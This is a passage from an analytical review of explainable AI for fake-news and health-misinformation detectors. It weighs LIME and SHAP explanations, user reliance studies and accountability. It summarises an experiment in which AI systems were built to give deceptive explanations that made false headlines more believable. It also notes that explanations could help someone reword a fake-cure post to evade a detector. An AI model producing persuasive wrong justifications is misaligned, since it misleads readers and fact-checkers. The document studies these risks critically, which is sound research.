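Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that such detectors learn to recognise a dataset rather than machine authorship, but one of their results complicates this conclusion. On a third dataset, a single classifier trained on the first benchmark had an average F1 score of 64.0, while a combination of four classifiers trained on the same data scored 94.61. If the features had captured only quirks of the first benchmark, combining classifiers should not have helped so much. Some of the failure may have come from how individual classifiers weighted the features or set their thresholds.

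### Why explanations can expose a shortcut but not rule one out

One bad reason may be enough to reject a classifier, but to approve it on the strength of its explanations, a reviewer would have to know that no bad reasons remain, and explanations don't establish that. After González Silot and colleagues removed links and hashtags, SHAP showed that the classifier was also relying on names. After they replaced the names as well, scores on unfamiliar collections still ranged from 42 to 67, compared with 90 to 97 on familiar ones. Further shortcuts, different labelling standards or a badly placed threshold could explain the remaining gap, and a list of influential words can't establish which.

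Reviewers also have to recognise a shortcut. "Netflix" stands out because nobody thinks it makes a health claim false. But one of the posts analysed begins "states reported 1121 deaths", and a classifier might count "reported" and "deaths" towards "real" because health agencies published daily figures in that form. A reviewer would probably accept those words as signs of sober reporting, and the classifier would then pass an invented death toll in the same format. The link that Patel and colleagues found between statistical sources and "real" might likewise reflect either quality or a house style, and the SHAP chart would look the same in both cases.

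Some shortcuts are not words, so highlighted words cannot show them clearly. If a classifier relies on text length, deleting any word in LIME changes the output a little, and the effect is spread over all the word scores. Pudasaini and colleagues could discover the role of paragraph count only because they had made it a feature.

The explanation for the human-written Wikipedia entry that Morloher and colleagues examined reveals very little. The words that pushed the detector towards "AI" included "John", "original" and "an", each with a score of 0.0149. The researchers suspect that the detector penalises formal, factual prose with little variation, but they acknowledge that they didn't measure that variation. The three scores fit many other hypotheses, and a reader who didn't already suspect a problem with encyclopaedic writing would be unlikely to infer one from them.

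The choice of examples can also hide bad reasons. Rudin shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label give readers false confidence, since the maps could be identical across labels even if the model were always wrong. This problem doesn't arise with LIME and two labels, because a word that raises the probability of "fake" lowers the probability of "real" by the same amount. But a developer who demonstrates a detector only on headlines it classified correctly would create similar false confidence. In the example above, "Vaccine contains microchip" would make a convincing demonstration, and only the debunking would show what was wrong.

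In the 2020 talk that the Schwartz Reisman Institute describes, Marzyeh Ghassemi argued that knowing how a medical model works does not automatically reveal the biases it has learned, because an auditor also has to know what biases the clinical data contain. She also argued that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data came from a different population or because a new disease has appeared. Similarly, a fact-checker could be told that the detector was trained on pandemic claims and celebrity gossip and has never been tested on claims about weight-loss drugs. That notice would be a better reason for caution than any highlighted words, and it wouldn't require explaining the individual verdict.

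### When highlighted features do justify a verdict

Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that post-hoc explanations can supply "public justificatory reasons", which other people can inspect and assess. The article is a reply to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who holds that scientists cannot take proper responsibility for classifications made by an opaque system. Peters compares such a system with a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease, pointing to amyloid plaques on a scan and citing years of training and a record of accurate diagnoses. Nobody can inspect the mental process behind the diagnosis, but these are still good reasons to accept it. Peters thinks software could offer the same kind of reasons by highlighting the features that mattered most to a classification and reporting the model's training and accuracy.

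Highlighting part of a brain scan can help justify a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease because amyloid plaques are themselves a sign of the disease. A radiologist who looks at the highlighted region learns something about the patient, regardless of how the software used that region. But when a fake-news detector highlights the word "hoax" in an article about vaccines, a reader learns nothing about vaccines from the word. The detector's training and record of accuracy still support its verdict, but they would support it equally well without the highlights.

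Even with scans, the software has to highlight the right place. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* quotes Rajpurkar, a researcher on a study of heat maps for medical images, as concluding that the maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

Several of Peters's other examples concern finding faults. LIME or SHAP can reveal that race or gender had an undue influence, or that an image classifier relied on something irrelevant. Developers can then remove the feature, retrain the model and run SHAP again, as González Silot and colleagues did. Peters also doesn't treat explanation as sufficient. The article's conditions for trusting developers include accuracy, expert validation, continued monitoring and explanations that are faithful enough for the purpose. This defence fits the view that explanations are more useful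 for finding bad reasons than for confirming good ones, and it gives little support to the stronger claim by Patel and colleagues.

The radiologist example suggests that highlighting can justify a verdict when the highlighted material is itself evidence for the label. If the label describes the text, as in "this review is negative" or "this article mentions the price", pointing to the right words may be enough to show that the label is correct. "Fake" describes the relation between a text and the world, so the words alone can show that a text is fake only in unusual cases, such as a headline that contradicts itself.

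### Interpretable models as an alternative

The interpretable models that Rudin recommends remove the problem of unfaithful explanations. Rudin disputes the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, arguing that this is often untrue for structured data with meaningful features. For example, a three-rule model that uses only a person's age and number of past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

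Rudin also argues that interpretable models help developers improve their data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant gains. Users can also see what an interpretable model leaves out. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a transparent model, a judge could see the omission and weigh the seriousness of the crime separately.

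Headlines are not structured data of this kind, and a simple model performs worse on them. The logistic regression that Patel and colleagues tested had an F1 score of 0.68, against 0.88 for DistilBERT. It would miss 350 of every 1,000 fake items, while DistilBERT would miss 130. About 29% of its flags would be wrong, compared with 11% of DistilBERT's.

That gap may be smaller on new sources, since the test items came from the same datasets as the training items and a more flexible model can exploit more of their quirks. Experiments by Pudasaini and colleagues give this some support. From the first benchmark to the second, logistic regression fell from 95.48 to 76.53, while the ensemble of decision trees fell further, from 96.94 to 67.23. In the opposite direction, logistic regression did best of the four classifiers, with 82.84, but another linear model did worst, with 78.05. Simplicity may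 therefore have helped, but not consistently.

Making a model interpretable also doesn't make the words it uses evidence about a claim. The model that misjudged "The vaccine microchip story is a hoax" was itself a logistic regression. Paragraph count is a very easy feature to understand, but it had little to do with who wrote the text. A reviewer is more likely to question a large weight on "number of paragraphs" than small scores on "John", "original" and "an". An interpretable model therefore makes some bad reasons easier to find, but the reviewer still needs independent knowledge to decide which reasons are bad.

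Grote defends interpretable models for some medical uses but is wary of a general preference for simple ones. Philosophers and scientists tend to prefer simple theories because they seem more elegant or closer to the truth. Grote thinks this intuition is not enough and that opacity matters when it gets in the way of a particular purpose. In medicine, these purposes include ensuring that a model works in new hospitals and helping doctors make good decisions with it. Transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new hospitals, since an opaque model trained on very varied data might generalise well and a transparent one might not. Grote doubts, though, that more data would be enough in medicine, where datasets are small, and thinks there are too many potential shortcuts for developers to remove them all beforehand.

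Grote therefore distinguishes between using only simple models, which may not be feasible for tasks such as reading medical images, and building interpretable parts into a neural network. One such network reads mammograms by imitating how radiologists reason from earlier cases. A comparable system for headlines might show the most similar claims that fact-checkers have already investigated. For the headline that calls the microchip story a hoax, it could show a fact-check of the original rumour. An editor who read that fact-check would learn that the vaccine contains no microchip and could see that the headline was right, even if the system had labelled it fake.

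### Systems that apply criteria or cite evidence

Developers can also change the question so that the text itself contains the answer. Liu, Alsghaier and colleagues did this for health news in *Visualizing the Interpretation of a Criteria-Driven System*. They used reviews from HealthNewsReview.org, where experts rated news stories and press releases about treatments and tests against ten criteria. They chose three: whether an article adequately discusses costs, whether it explains or quantifies harms, and whether it identifies conflicts of interest. Their system classifies the whole article on each criterion and highlights sentences as evidence. One version uses LIME and expert-chosen patterns to find keywords, then highlights sentences that contain them. Another uses a separate classifier trained on evidence sentences from 100 articles.

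The system's AUROC was 0.88 for costs, 0.76 for harms and 0.73 for conflicts of interest. Highlighting became less accurate as the number of highlighted sentences grew. To stay at least 75% accurate, the system could highlight only one to six sentences, depending on the criterion and the method.

LIME is more useful here than in a fake-news detector because the criteria concern the content of the article. If the system highlights a sentence that gives the monthly price of a drug, readers can see that the article mentions cost, even if they don't know how the classifier works. They can also easily tell when a highlighted sentence is irrelevant.

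A negative result is harder to check. If an article doesn't mention harms, there is no sentence to highlight, and a reader has to read the whole article to confirm the omission. The researchers also merged the ratings "unsatisfactory" and "not applicable", so the system may mark down an article on a criterion that doesn't apply to it. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, systems of this type do not determine whether the news is true. The report about the blood pressure pill could quantify the risk of fainting, give the price and declare every conflict of interest, and still be wrong about the risk. An editor could use the result to improve the article but would have to verify the article's claims some other way.

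Other systems look for evidence outside the text. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a claim, and a language model then judges whether they support or contradict it. For the two microchip headlines, the search might return the same list of vaccine ingredients. The model would have to infer that the list contradicts "Vaccine contains microchip" and supports the headline that calls the story a hoax. An editor can read the list and check that inference, which highlighted words don't allow.

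Patel and colleagues discuss this line of work in their literature review, although their own detector does not retrieve anything. They describe systems that break a complicated claim into smaller factual statements, verify each one and record the steps. In the research they summarise, language models usually did better at planning such checks and writing justifications than at simply assigning a label. They also report that results vary widely with the language, the popularity of the subject and the amount of information online. A new rumour in a language with few reliable online sources would therefore be hard for these systems, and fact-checkers may most need help with such rumours.

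A system that cites sources may also retrieve an outdated page, misread a good one or cite a passage that doesn't support the verdict. The faithfulness problem remains too, because a language model could reach its verdict from memory and attach a source afterwards. But the editor depends less on faithfulness here. If the system finds a regulator's warning that the blood pressure pill can cause fainting, that warning is a reason to believe the report, however the model reached its verdict.

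The editor still depends on what the system retrieves. Suppose it shows three early trials in which no patient fainted and leaves out the regulator's later warning. Every passage would be accurate and relevant, but the editor could read them all carefully and still reject a true report.

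## Whether explanations produce well-placed trust

The same highlighted words can lead an expert to overrule a classifier's verdict and a hurried reader to believe it. The content of an explanation therefore doesn't determine how people will use it, and the argument for deployment depends on their using it well. Patel and colleagues expect explanations to strengthen users' trust, but stronger trust helps only when the verdicts are correct. Researchers have tested this with ordinary readers, journalists, radiologists and factory workers, and the results vary widely, partly because the systems made mistakes at very different rates.

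### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as psychological confidence in a system, which can come from understanding, familiarity or perceived competence, and reliance as practical dependence on the system. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. A detector is trustworthy for a task if it does the task well enough to deserve reliance. A polished interface can raise trust without making a detector more trustworthy, and an accurate but unfamiliar detector may get less trust than it deserves.

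People's reported trust can also differ from their behaviour. Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021), in a paper on warning labels for false news, describe a 2019 experiment in which explanations did not raise reported trust but did make people more likely to switch their answers to match the system's recommendation. These switches did not necessarily improve accuracy, because the system was sometimes wrong.

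Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. A higher trust rating is not evidence of appropriate reliance, since a person who believes every output will also report high trust. The experiment by Ayoub and colleagues has this weakness, because they counted higher trust in their COVID-19 detector as a success.

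### How the error rate changes the result

Suppose that volunteers sort headlines into "real" and "fake" with advice from a classifier. Without explanations, they accept 80% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. There are only two labels, so anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer. If *a* is the share of advice that is right, *R* the share of right advice that people accept and *W* the share of wrong advice that they accept, then

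$$\text{users' accuracy} = aR + (1-a)(1-W)$$

| Share of advice that is right | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 74% | 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 79.5% |
| 50% | 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 60% | 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 55% |

In both rows, explanations add 10 percentage points to the acceptance of right advice and 20 to the acceptance of wrong advice. They therefore help only if right advice is more than twice as common as wrong advice, which means the classifier must be right more than two-thirds of the time. Researchers would conclude from one experiment that explanations help and from the other that they do harm, even though the explanations affect people's behaviour in the same way in both.

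Even in the first row, where accuracy improved, people were worse at telling right advice from wrong when they had explanations. The gap between how often they accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice shrank from 20 percentage points without explanations to 10 with them. Their accuracy rose only because they accepted more advice of both kinds, and most of it was right. They would have scored 85% by accepting all of it.

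The relevant error rate may differ from the one a developer advertises. The classifier in the example near the start, which flagged 130 of 1,000 headlines, labelled 93% of all headlines correctly, but only 62% of its flags were right. If people see explanations mainly beside flagged headlines, the relevant accuracy is 62%, which is below the break-even point. With the acceptance rates above, explanations would lower people's accuracy on those headlines from 64.6% to 63.1%.

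### Readers and crowdworkers

Epstein and colleagues tested explanations of warning labels on 1,473 Americans. Each person looked at 20 social media posts, half of them false, and rated from 1 to 6 how likely they were to share each one. One group saw no labels. Another saw a warning on every false post and was told that the warnings came from a system combining AI with ratings from ordinary users. A third group saw the same warnings with an explanation of how the system worked.

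Without labels, people rated true posts 0.27 points higher than false ones. Plain warnings widened the difference to about 0.40, and warnings with explanations to about 0.48. The additional increase from explanations was not statistically significant, and people who saw explanations did not report more trust in the labels.

Epstein and colleagues deliberately used only correct labels in this experiment, and they acknowledge that accepting more of the system's recommendations therefore amounts to judging better. A real detector would also flag some true posts, and anything that made its warnings more persuasive would also make those mistakes more persuasive. The explanation was the same on every post and described the labelling process in general, so the result may not apply to highlighted words, which are supposed to explain one particular verdict.

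Even in a paid survey, some participants who were shown labels reported seeing none. Those shown plain warnings more often remembered a warning with an explanation than one without. Readers scrolling through a social media feed would probably pay even less attention.

Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, tested something closer to the system that Patel and colleagues propose. They recruited 220 crowdworkers and analysed data from 201. Each person had to choose 12 true stories to share from a queue in which half the stories were false. Some worked without the detector, some saw its verdicts, and some saw its verdicts with one or more kinds of explanation. The researchers arranged the queue so that the detector was right 75% of the time.

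When people had the verdicts and every kind of explanation, 75% of the stories they shared were true, compared with 68% when they worked alone. This difference was borderline statistically significant. Explanations did not significantly improve on the verdicts alone.

Highlighted keywords had a much clearer effect and made people trust the detector less. People who saw a keyword heatmap agreed with 51% of the detector's verdicts, while every other group agreed with about 70%. They also guessed, on average, that the detector was right 46% of the time, far below its actual accuracy.

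Mohseni and colleagues consider this loss of trust appropriate, because the highlights showed that the detector was judging stories by their keywords. They have some evidence that people learned this from the highlights. When they asked people to describe the detector's reasoning, 64% of the keyword group mentioned keywords, compared with 18% of the group that saw only verdicts.

But if a detector is right three times out of four, people should agree with it more than half the time. The agreement rate also combines right and wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show whether people had learned to spot the detector's mistakes or had become suspicious of everything. The keyword group was the worst at predicting the detector's next verdict, at 55%, but only its difference from the group given every kind of explanation (62%) was significant.

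Explanations in full sentences look more promising at first. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, had GPT-4o write explanations of two kinds. Content explanations dealt with a claim's wording, such as emotional language, and social explanations dealt with its context, such as the speaker's record of accuracy. In the first experiment, 213 people judged eight claims about COVID-19:

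| What people saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 58% |
| Content explanation | 73% |
| Social explanation | 71% |
| Both, in agreement | 85% |
| Both, in conflict | 61% |

These gains are large, but they may not come from the reasons given in the explanations. Each explanation argued that a claim was true or misleading, and no group saw a verdict without reasons. People who just adopted the verdict could have improved as much.

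The 85% also depends heavily on which claims the researchers used. Gong and colleagues report that, while the explanations were being prepared, GPT-4o's detection accuracy was 44% for claims where the two explanations agreed and 87% for claims where they conflicted. People could hardly have scored 85% by following explanations that were right only 44% of the time, so the agreeing explanations in the experiment were probably right much more often. On new claims, agreeing explanations might be both the most convincing and the least reliable.

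People judged claims less accurately with conflicting explanations than with a single explanation, yet they rated the conflicting explanations as more useful. In a second experiment, with 231 people, those who saw conflicting explanations were right about 22% to 35% of the time, depending on the subject and the order of the explanations. Those who saw no explanations were right 48% of the time on COVID-19 and 56% on politics. The researchers did not include the group without explanations in their statistical tests, so this comparison is only suggestive.

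Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, let people check an AI system's explanations against evidence. The 208 participants assessed eight claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. For each claim, they saw the system's verdict and certainty score, and they could open two evidence documents in the same window. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. By design, the system was wrong on half of the claims.

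Participants used 73% of the system's correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones. Neither kind of explanation changed these figures significantly, so explanations showed no sign of increasing overreliance. Participants reported basing 68% of their decisions at least partly on the evidence, more than on any other source of information. Those who reported more trust in the system tended to use the evidence less, which is a good reason not to treat high trust as a goal in itself.

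People read less when they had explanations. In the group without them, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Reading less did no measurable harm, but the conditions were favourable. The explanations quoted specific passages from the evidence, the documents were one click away, and the researchers had told people to treat them as reasonably reliable. Everybody had access to the evidence, so the experiment did not test the effect of explanations without it.

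### Journalists

Journalists differ from crowdworkers in ways that could change all of these results. They know more about how false stories spread, they can call a source, and their reputations depend on being right. *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few studies to have tested both groups, with more than 400 crowdworkers and 27 journalists, according to the research institute BIFOLD. Explanations helped the crowdworkers detect disinformation but did not improve the journalists' performance.

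Perhaps the journalists had already noticed what the explanations pointed out, such as loaded wording or a missing source. But with only 27 journalists, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. A later publication by some of the same researchers, *Beyond Transparency*, draws on 406 participants, again including both crowdworkers and journalists. Explanations made the systems seem clearer and more useful but did not consistently improve users' performance.

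A positive result from crowdworkers is not enough to show that a classifier is fit for journalism, because the people who would use it may gain nothing from the same explanation. *Show Me the Work* (2025), which draws on interviews with fact-checkers, also raises the possibility that a journalist's needs vary from one task to the next.

### Explanations that persuade without informing

People's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to what they have learned from it. Schoenegger and colleagues showed this with detectors of AI-written text. Their 36 participants, students and doctoral researchers with a background in computer science, looked at a detector's decisions on one set of documents and predicted its decisions on another. They then saw explanations for the first set and predicted the detector's decisions on the second set again.

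After participants saw LIME explanations, their accuracy in predicting the detector's decisions fell from 74% to 64%, a statistically significant drop. Accuracy rose from 76% to 78% with SHAP and hardly changed with Anchor, a method that produces if-then rules, but neither change was significant. Yet participants rated LIME the most useful of the three methods, and they tended to agree that its explanations helped them understand how the detector worked.

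Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that length was a factor, because LIME displayed only the ten most influential words while SHAP scored every word. A short list is easier to read but may encourage people to generalise from too little evidence. The sample was small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The researchers advise against building these combinations of detectors and explanations into systems for untrained users, but think they can still be useful for inspecting models.

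An explanation doesn't need content to gain users' trust. A placebo explanation looks like a reason but conveys no information, as in "this headline is fake because our analysis found signs of fakery". Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which people reported similar levels of trust whether they saw placebo or genuine explanations. If Patel and colleagues found that users trust their detector more with explanations, that would not show that the highlighted words contributed to the increase. To test this, they would need a comparison group that saw placebo explanations.

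Research on how people respond to requests suggests when an empty explanation will persuade them. Epstein and colleagues describe a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz in which a relevant reason persuaded people no better than an empty one when little was at stake. When the stakes were slightly higher, the quality of the reason mattered. A reader who glances at a warning label has little at stake in any one post, but a fact-checker who will publish a verdict under their own name has more reason to notice that an explanation is empty.

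Explanations that support a wrong verdict can do more damage than empty ones. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after feedback from an AI system. About half rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia. Roughly half of the feedback was deliberately wrong. Some people saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early large language model.

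A wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72 points. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not measurably better protected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's subject were somewhat more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

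Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines less when the stated reason, even if true, would not have supported the verdict. Readers therefore have some protection against poorly reasoned explanations, but not against a well-constructed argument from a false premise.

Danry and colleagues selected the explanations for quality, so the results apply to wrong explanations that are nearly as persuasive as they can be. One published trivia example wrongly treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the correct answer, that flight recorders are bright orange, as the deception. That error does not affect the results for headlines, because different participants rated the headlines.

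A developer could recreate the experiment's situation without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose DistilBERT labels the true report about the blood pressure pill as fake, and a language model then writes a justification. The reader gets a wrong verdict with fluent reasons. The full title of *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) ends with the same warning, "Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong".

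### Radiologists and factory workers

Explanations have produced their best results with people who inspect images for a living. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised experiments. In the first, workers at a Siemens factory checked 200 images of electronic products for defects. In the second, 113 radiologists in the United States checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw a score from an AI system, and some also saw a heatmap marking the part of the image the score was based on.

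Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a person's accuracy on images with a problem and on images without one. Heatmaps raised it from 88.6% to 96.3% for the factory workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% for the radiologists. The AI systems alone reached 95.6% and 82.2%, respectively, so on average people did worse than the AI when they saw only the score and slightly better when they also saw heatmaps. The factory workers took about five seconds per image with or without heatmaps.

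Acceptance rates reveal how the improvements came about. The table sets them beside the rates for the crowdworkers in the experiment by Warren and colleagues, where the differences between groups were not significant:

| Users and type of explanation | Right advice accepted, without and with explanations | Wrong advice accepted, without and with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, heatmap | 93.5% → 98.6% | 13.6% → 3.1% |
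| Radiologists, heatmap | 72.4% → 82.1% | 42.3% → 49.2% |
| Crowdworkers, reasons for the verdict | 72.8% → 76.1% | 35.5% → 39.5% |
| Crowdworkers, reasons for uncertainty | 72.8% → 71.4% | 35.5% → 32.1% |

Only the factory workers clearly moved towards appropriate reliance, accepting more right advice and much less wrong advice. The radiologists accepted more of both. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong advice widened only from 30 to 33 percentage points, so most of their improvement came from deferring to an AI that was usually right. By the formula above, this shift helps whenever more than about 42% of the advice is right. The radiologists' system was right far more often than that, but the same shift would do harm with a system that failed badly on a new kind of image.

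Hatherley and colleagues overlook this difference when they defend post-hoc explanations in medicine. They quote Senoner and colleagues' general conclusion that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule wrong predictions. That was true in the factory, but the radiologists overruled 57.7% of the wrong predictions without heatmaps and 50.8% with them.

The defence still has some merit, because the radiologists became more accurate overall. They found 90.4% of lesions both with and without heatmaps, but raised fewer false alarms with them. Hatherley and colleagues also cite less favourable research on people working with AI. Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations failed to reduce automation bias, the habit of following automated cues instead of looking for information, and sometimes increased it. Jesus and colleagues (2021) found that people sometimes performed worse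 with explanations than without them. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that explanations can help under some conditions and that researchers need to establish which ones.

Health communication lacks much of what made the heatmaps useful. A radiologist can look for a lesion in the marked part of the image, but a highlighted word gives a reader no such evidence about a health claim. The radiologist also has years of practice in the task. Most people who see a warning on a post about insulin cannot judge the claim on their own, which is why they might need the warning.

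A radiologist also has to reach a decision about every image, while a reader can scroll past a label after half a second. In the experiment, the radiologists were cautious about missing lesions, which Senoner and colleagues consider natural because a missed lesion is more serious than a false alarm. In health communication, often neither error is clearly less serious. A false alarm about the blood pressure pill report, for example, could hide a real danger from many patients at once.

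Error rates are also likely to be less stable for rumour detection than for medical imaging. Lung lesions look much the same from year to year, but rumours change, so a detector that was right about last year's may be wrong about half of this year's. If explanations mainly make people defer more to the classifier, as they did with the radiologists, a benefit measured on old rumours could become a harm on new ones, even if people respond to explanations in the same way.

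### When explanations help

The factory experiment and the crowdworkers' use of evidence suggest that people rely on a system more appropriately when they can easily check its output. A worker who sees a heatmap over a missing component can confirm the defect at a glance. Gong and colleagues describe a theory by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) that would explain this. In this theory, people weigh the effort of working through an explanation against the benefit they expect, and they ignore explanations that require too much effort. According to Hatherley and colleagues, Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that explanations reduce overreliance in some circumstances.

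Readers seem much more likely to check evidence when it takes slightly less effort. Warren and colleagues put the evidence in the same window as the verdict, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, they report, 10% to 28% of people clicked, and in one case involving health questions about 7% did. The studies differed in other ways, so the placement of the evidence may not explain the whole gap. Still, if a platform puts a fact-check behind a link, most readers will probably see only the label.

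To make checking quick, an explanation must give readers evidence they can check the claim against. If a vaccine's ingredients are listed beside the claim that it contains a microchip, a reader can check the claim in a few seconds. Highlighted words can lead readers to accept a classifier's verdict sooner without helping them check it.

Another approach, cognitive forcing, requires people to make their own judgement before they see the system's. Warren and colleagues cite research by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who found that such techniques can reduce overreliance. Someone who has already written down "true, the regulator confirmed it" has a reason to question a verdict of "fake". If they had seen the verdict first, they might never have looked for the regulator's statement.

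Having people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's feedback does not fully protect them. Everyone in the experiment by Danry and colleagues rated each statement first, and deceptive explanations still changed their minds. There was no comparison group that saw the feedback first, so the early rating may still have reduced the explanations' effect. Committing first could also make people stubborn. In the first experiment by Gong and colleagues, people tended to keep their initial judgement whichever explanation they saw, which is a mistake if the system is right and they are wrong.

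Warren and colleagues also describe a related proposal by the computer scientist Tim Miller. The system presents evidence for and against each possible answer, without recommending one, and the person decides. For the report about the blood pressure pill, it might show the regulator's later warning alongside the early trials in which nobody fainted. Weighing the evidence takes more effort than reading a verdict, so this approach suits a fact-checker better than somebody scrolling through a feed.

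How much these techniques can improve reliance depends on how the classifier is used. In a ranked queue, a fact-checker could investigate a claim and record a verdict before the software reveals the score and the highlighted words. The claim's place in the queue would still reveal something about the score, unless the software shuffled each day's batch. Readers of a warning label can't practically judge the post first, because the label appears with it, so the platform has to rely on making the evidence easy to check. Neither recording a verdict first nor making the evidence easier to check can prevent a mistake in automatic demotion, because the software acts before anyone judges the post.

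## Whether explanations create accountability

An explanation cannot prevent a mistaken automatic demotion, but it might help the author get it reversed. An organisation can publish reasons for its decisions without having to answer for them, so explanations alone do not make anybody answerable for a detector's verdicts, although Patel and colleagues suggest this when they call their detector "responsible" and "auditable".

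### The parts of accountability

In a widely used definition, the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the public (*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, 2007). The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

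Suppose that a platform's software demotes the true report about the blood pressure pill and that the author receives a list of highlighted words. The list contributes to at most one part of this relationship:

| Part | In the case of the demoted report | What the highlighted words contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The platform, which chose the classifier and the threshold | Nothing |
| Forum | An appeals team, a regulator or a court | Nothing |
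| Duty to give reasons | The platform must justify the demotion | Some material for the reasons, but not the duty |
| Judgement | The forum decides whether the demotion was right | Almost nothing, since the words are not evidence about the pill |
| Consequence | The platform restores the report, fixes the classifier or pays a penalty | Nothing |

Even if the words an explanation highlights are reasons for a post's score, they don't fully justify demoting the post. A justification would also cover why the platform demotes posts with high scores and why it tolerates the resulting mistakes. People made those choices, so analyzing the classifier cannot justify them.

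The other parts of accountability depend on the forum knowing something about the decision, but it may not need to know which words influenced the classifier. An appeals team with the regulator's warning about the pill could reverse the demotion without knowing why the classifier made the mistake. Without a forum, the platform could publish word scores for every post and never have to restore any of the posts.

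The World Health Organization's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021) treats explanation and accountability as different things. One of its six principles covers transparency and explainability, and another covers responsibility and accountability. The accountability principle calls for ways to question decisions and obtain redress.

### What the author of a demoted post can contest

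Suppose the platform demotes posts that score at least 0.80, and "New blood pressure pill linked to fainting, doctors warn" scores 0.86. The explanation highlights "linked" and "warn". The author can object that health reporters use these words all the time. If the platform also lets authors test changes, the author might find that the score falls to 0.74 without "doctors warn".

An author may learn from an explanation how to change a classifier's verdict without being able to show that the verdict was wrong. Suppose an accurate health report is removed because a detector flagged a warning in it. The author could get the report restored by deleting the warning, but this would make it less useful to patients. Someone selling a fake cure could use the same information to get past the detector.

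The author's best argument is that the pill does cause fainting and that the regulator has confirmed it. The highlighted words are irrelevant to that argument. They also don't show which of the platform's rules the report supposedly broke, how much of its audience it lost, whether anyone at the platform looked at it, or whether the classifier regularly demotes true warnings about drugs. A pattern of such demotions would support a much stronger complaint than a single mistake, but an author can't detect a pattern from one explanation.

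Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that post-hoc explanations cannot support a real challenge to a decision. To contest a decision, the affected person must be able to examine the reasoning behind it and identify a specific point of disagreement. Leonelli objects that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging a different system's approximation of the model.

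This objection goes slightly too far, since an author who uses LIME to show that the verdict depended on the word "warn" has learned something about the classifier itself. But it is right about what an appeal could achieve, because showing whether the score for "warn" was accurate would not settle whether the report deserved demotion.

### What fact-checkers ask for

Fact-checkers have to answer to readers for their verdicts. For *Show Me the Work*, Greta Warren, Irina Shklovski and Isabelle Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents about the explanations they need from automated tools. One interviewee, from Poland, said that readers "have to trust me, and the tools that I use as well".

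Nine of the ten raised replicability. They want readers to be able to retrace a fact-check using the same websites, databases and pages. Three said they use free or open-source tools partly so readers can repeat the work. Nine also raised verifiability, meaning checking that the evidence is appropriate and supports the verdict. They prefer primary sources, such as court documents and official statistics, and would like a tool to point to the exact passage or video frame behind its verdict.

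Eight fact-checkers wanted explanations of uncertainty. One asked how a confidence of 65 differed from one of 74. Another would welcome a tool that was only 70% sure if it gave a reason, for example that a key report came from a scientist with a history of retracted papers. A figure of 70% without a reason would make this fact-checker more sceptical.

LIME and SHAP provide little accountability. Anyone with access to the classifier can run them again and get similar scores, but doing so doesn't check whether the claim is true. The detector that Patel and colleagues built consults no sources, so readers have no research to retrace. The highlights mark words in the claim instead of passages in the evidence. Neither tool's scores show whether the classifier's probability of "fake" is reliable.

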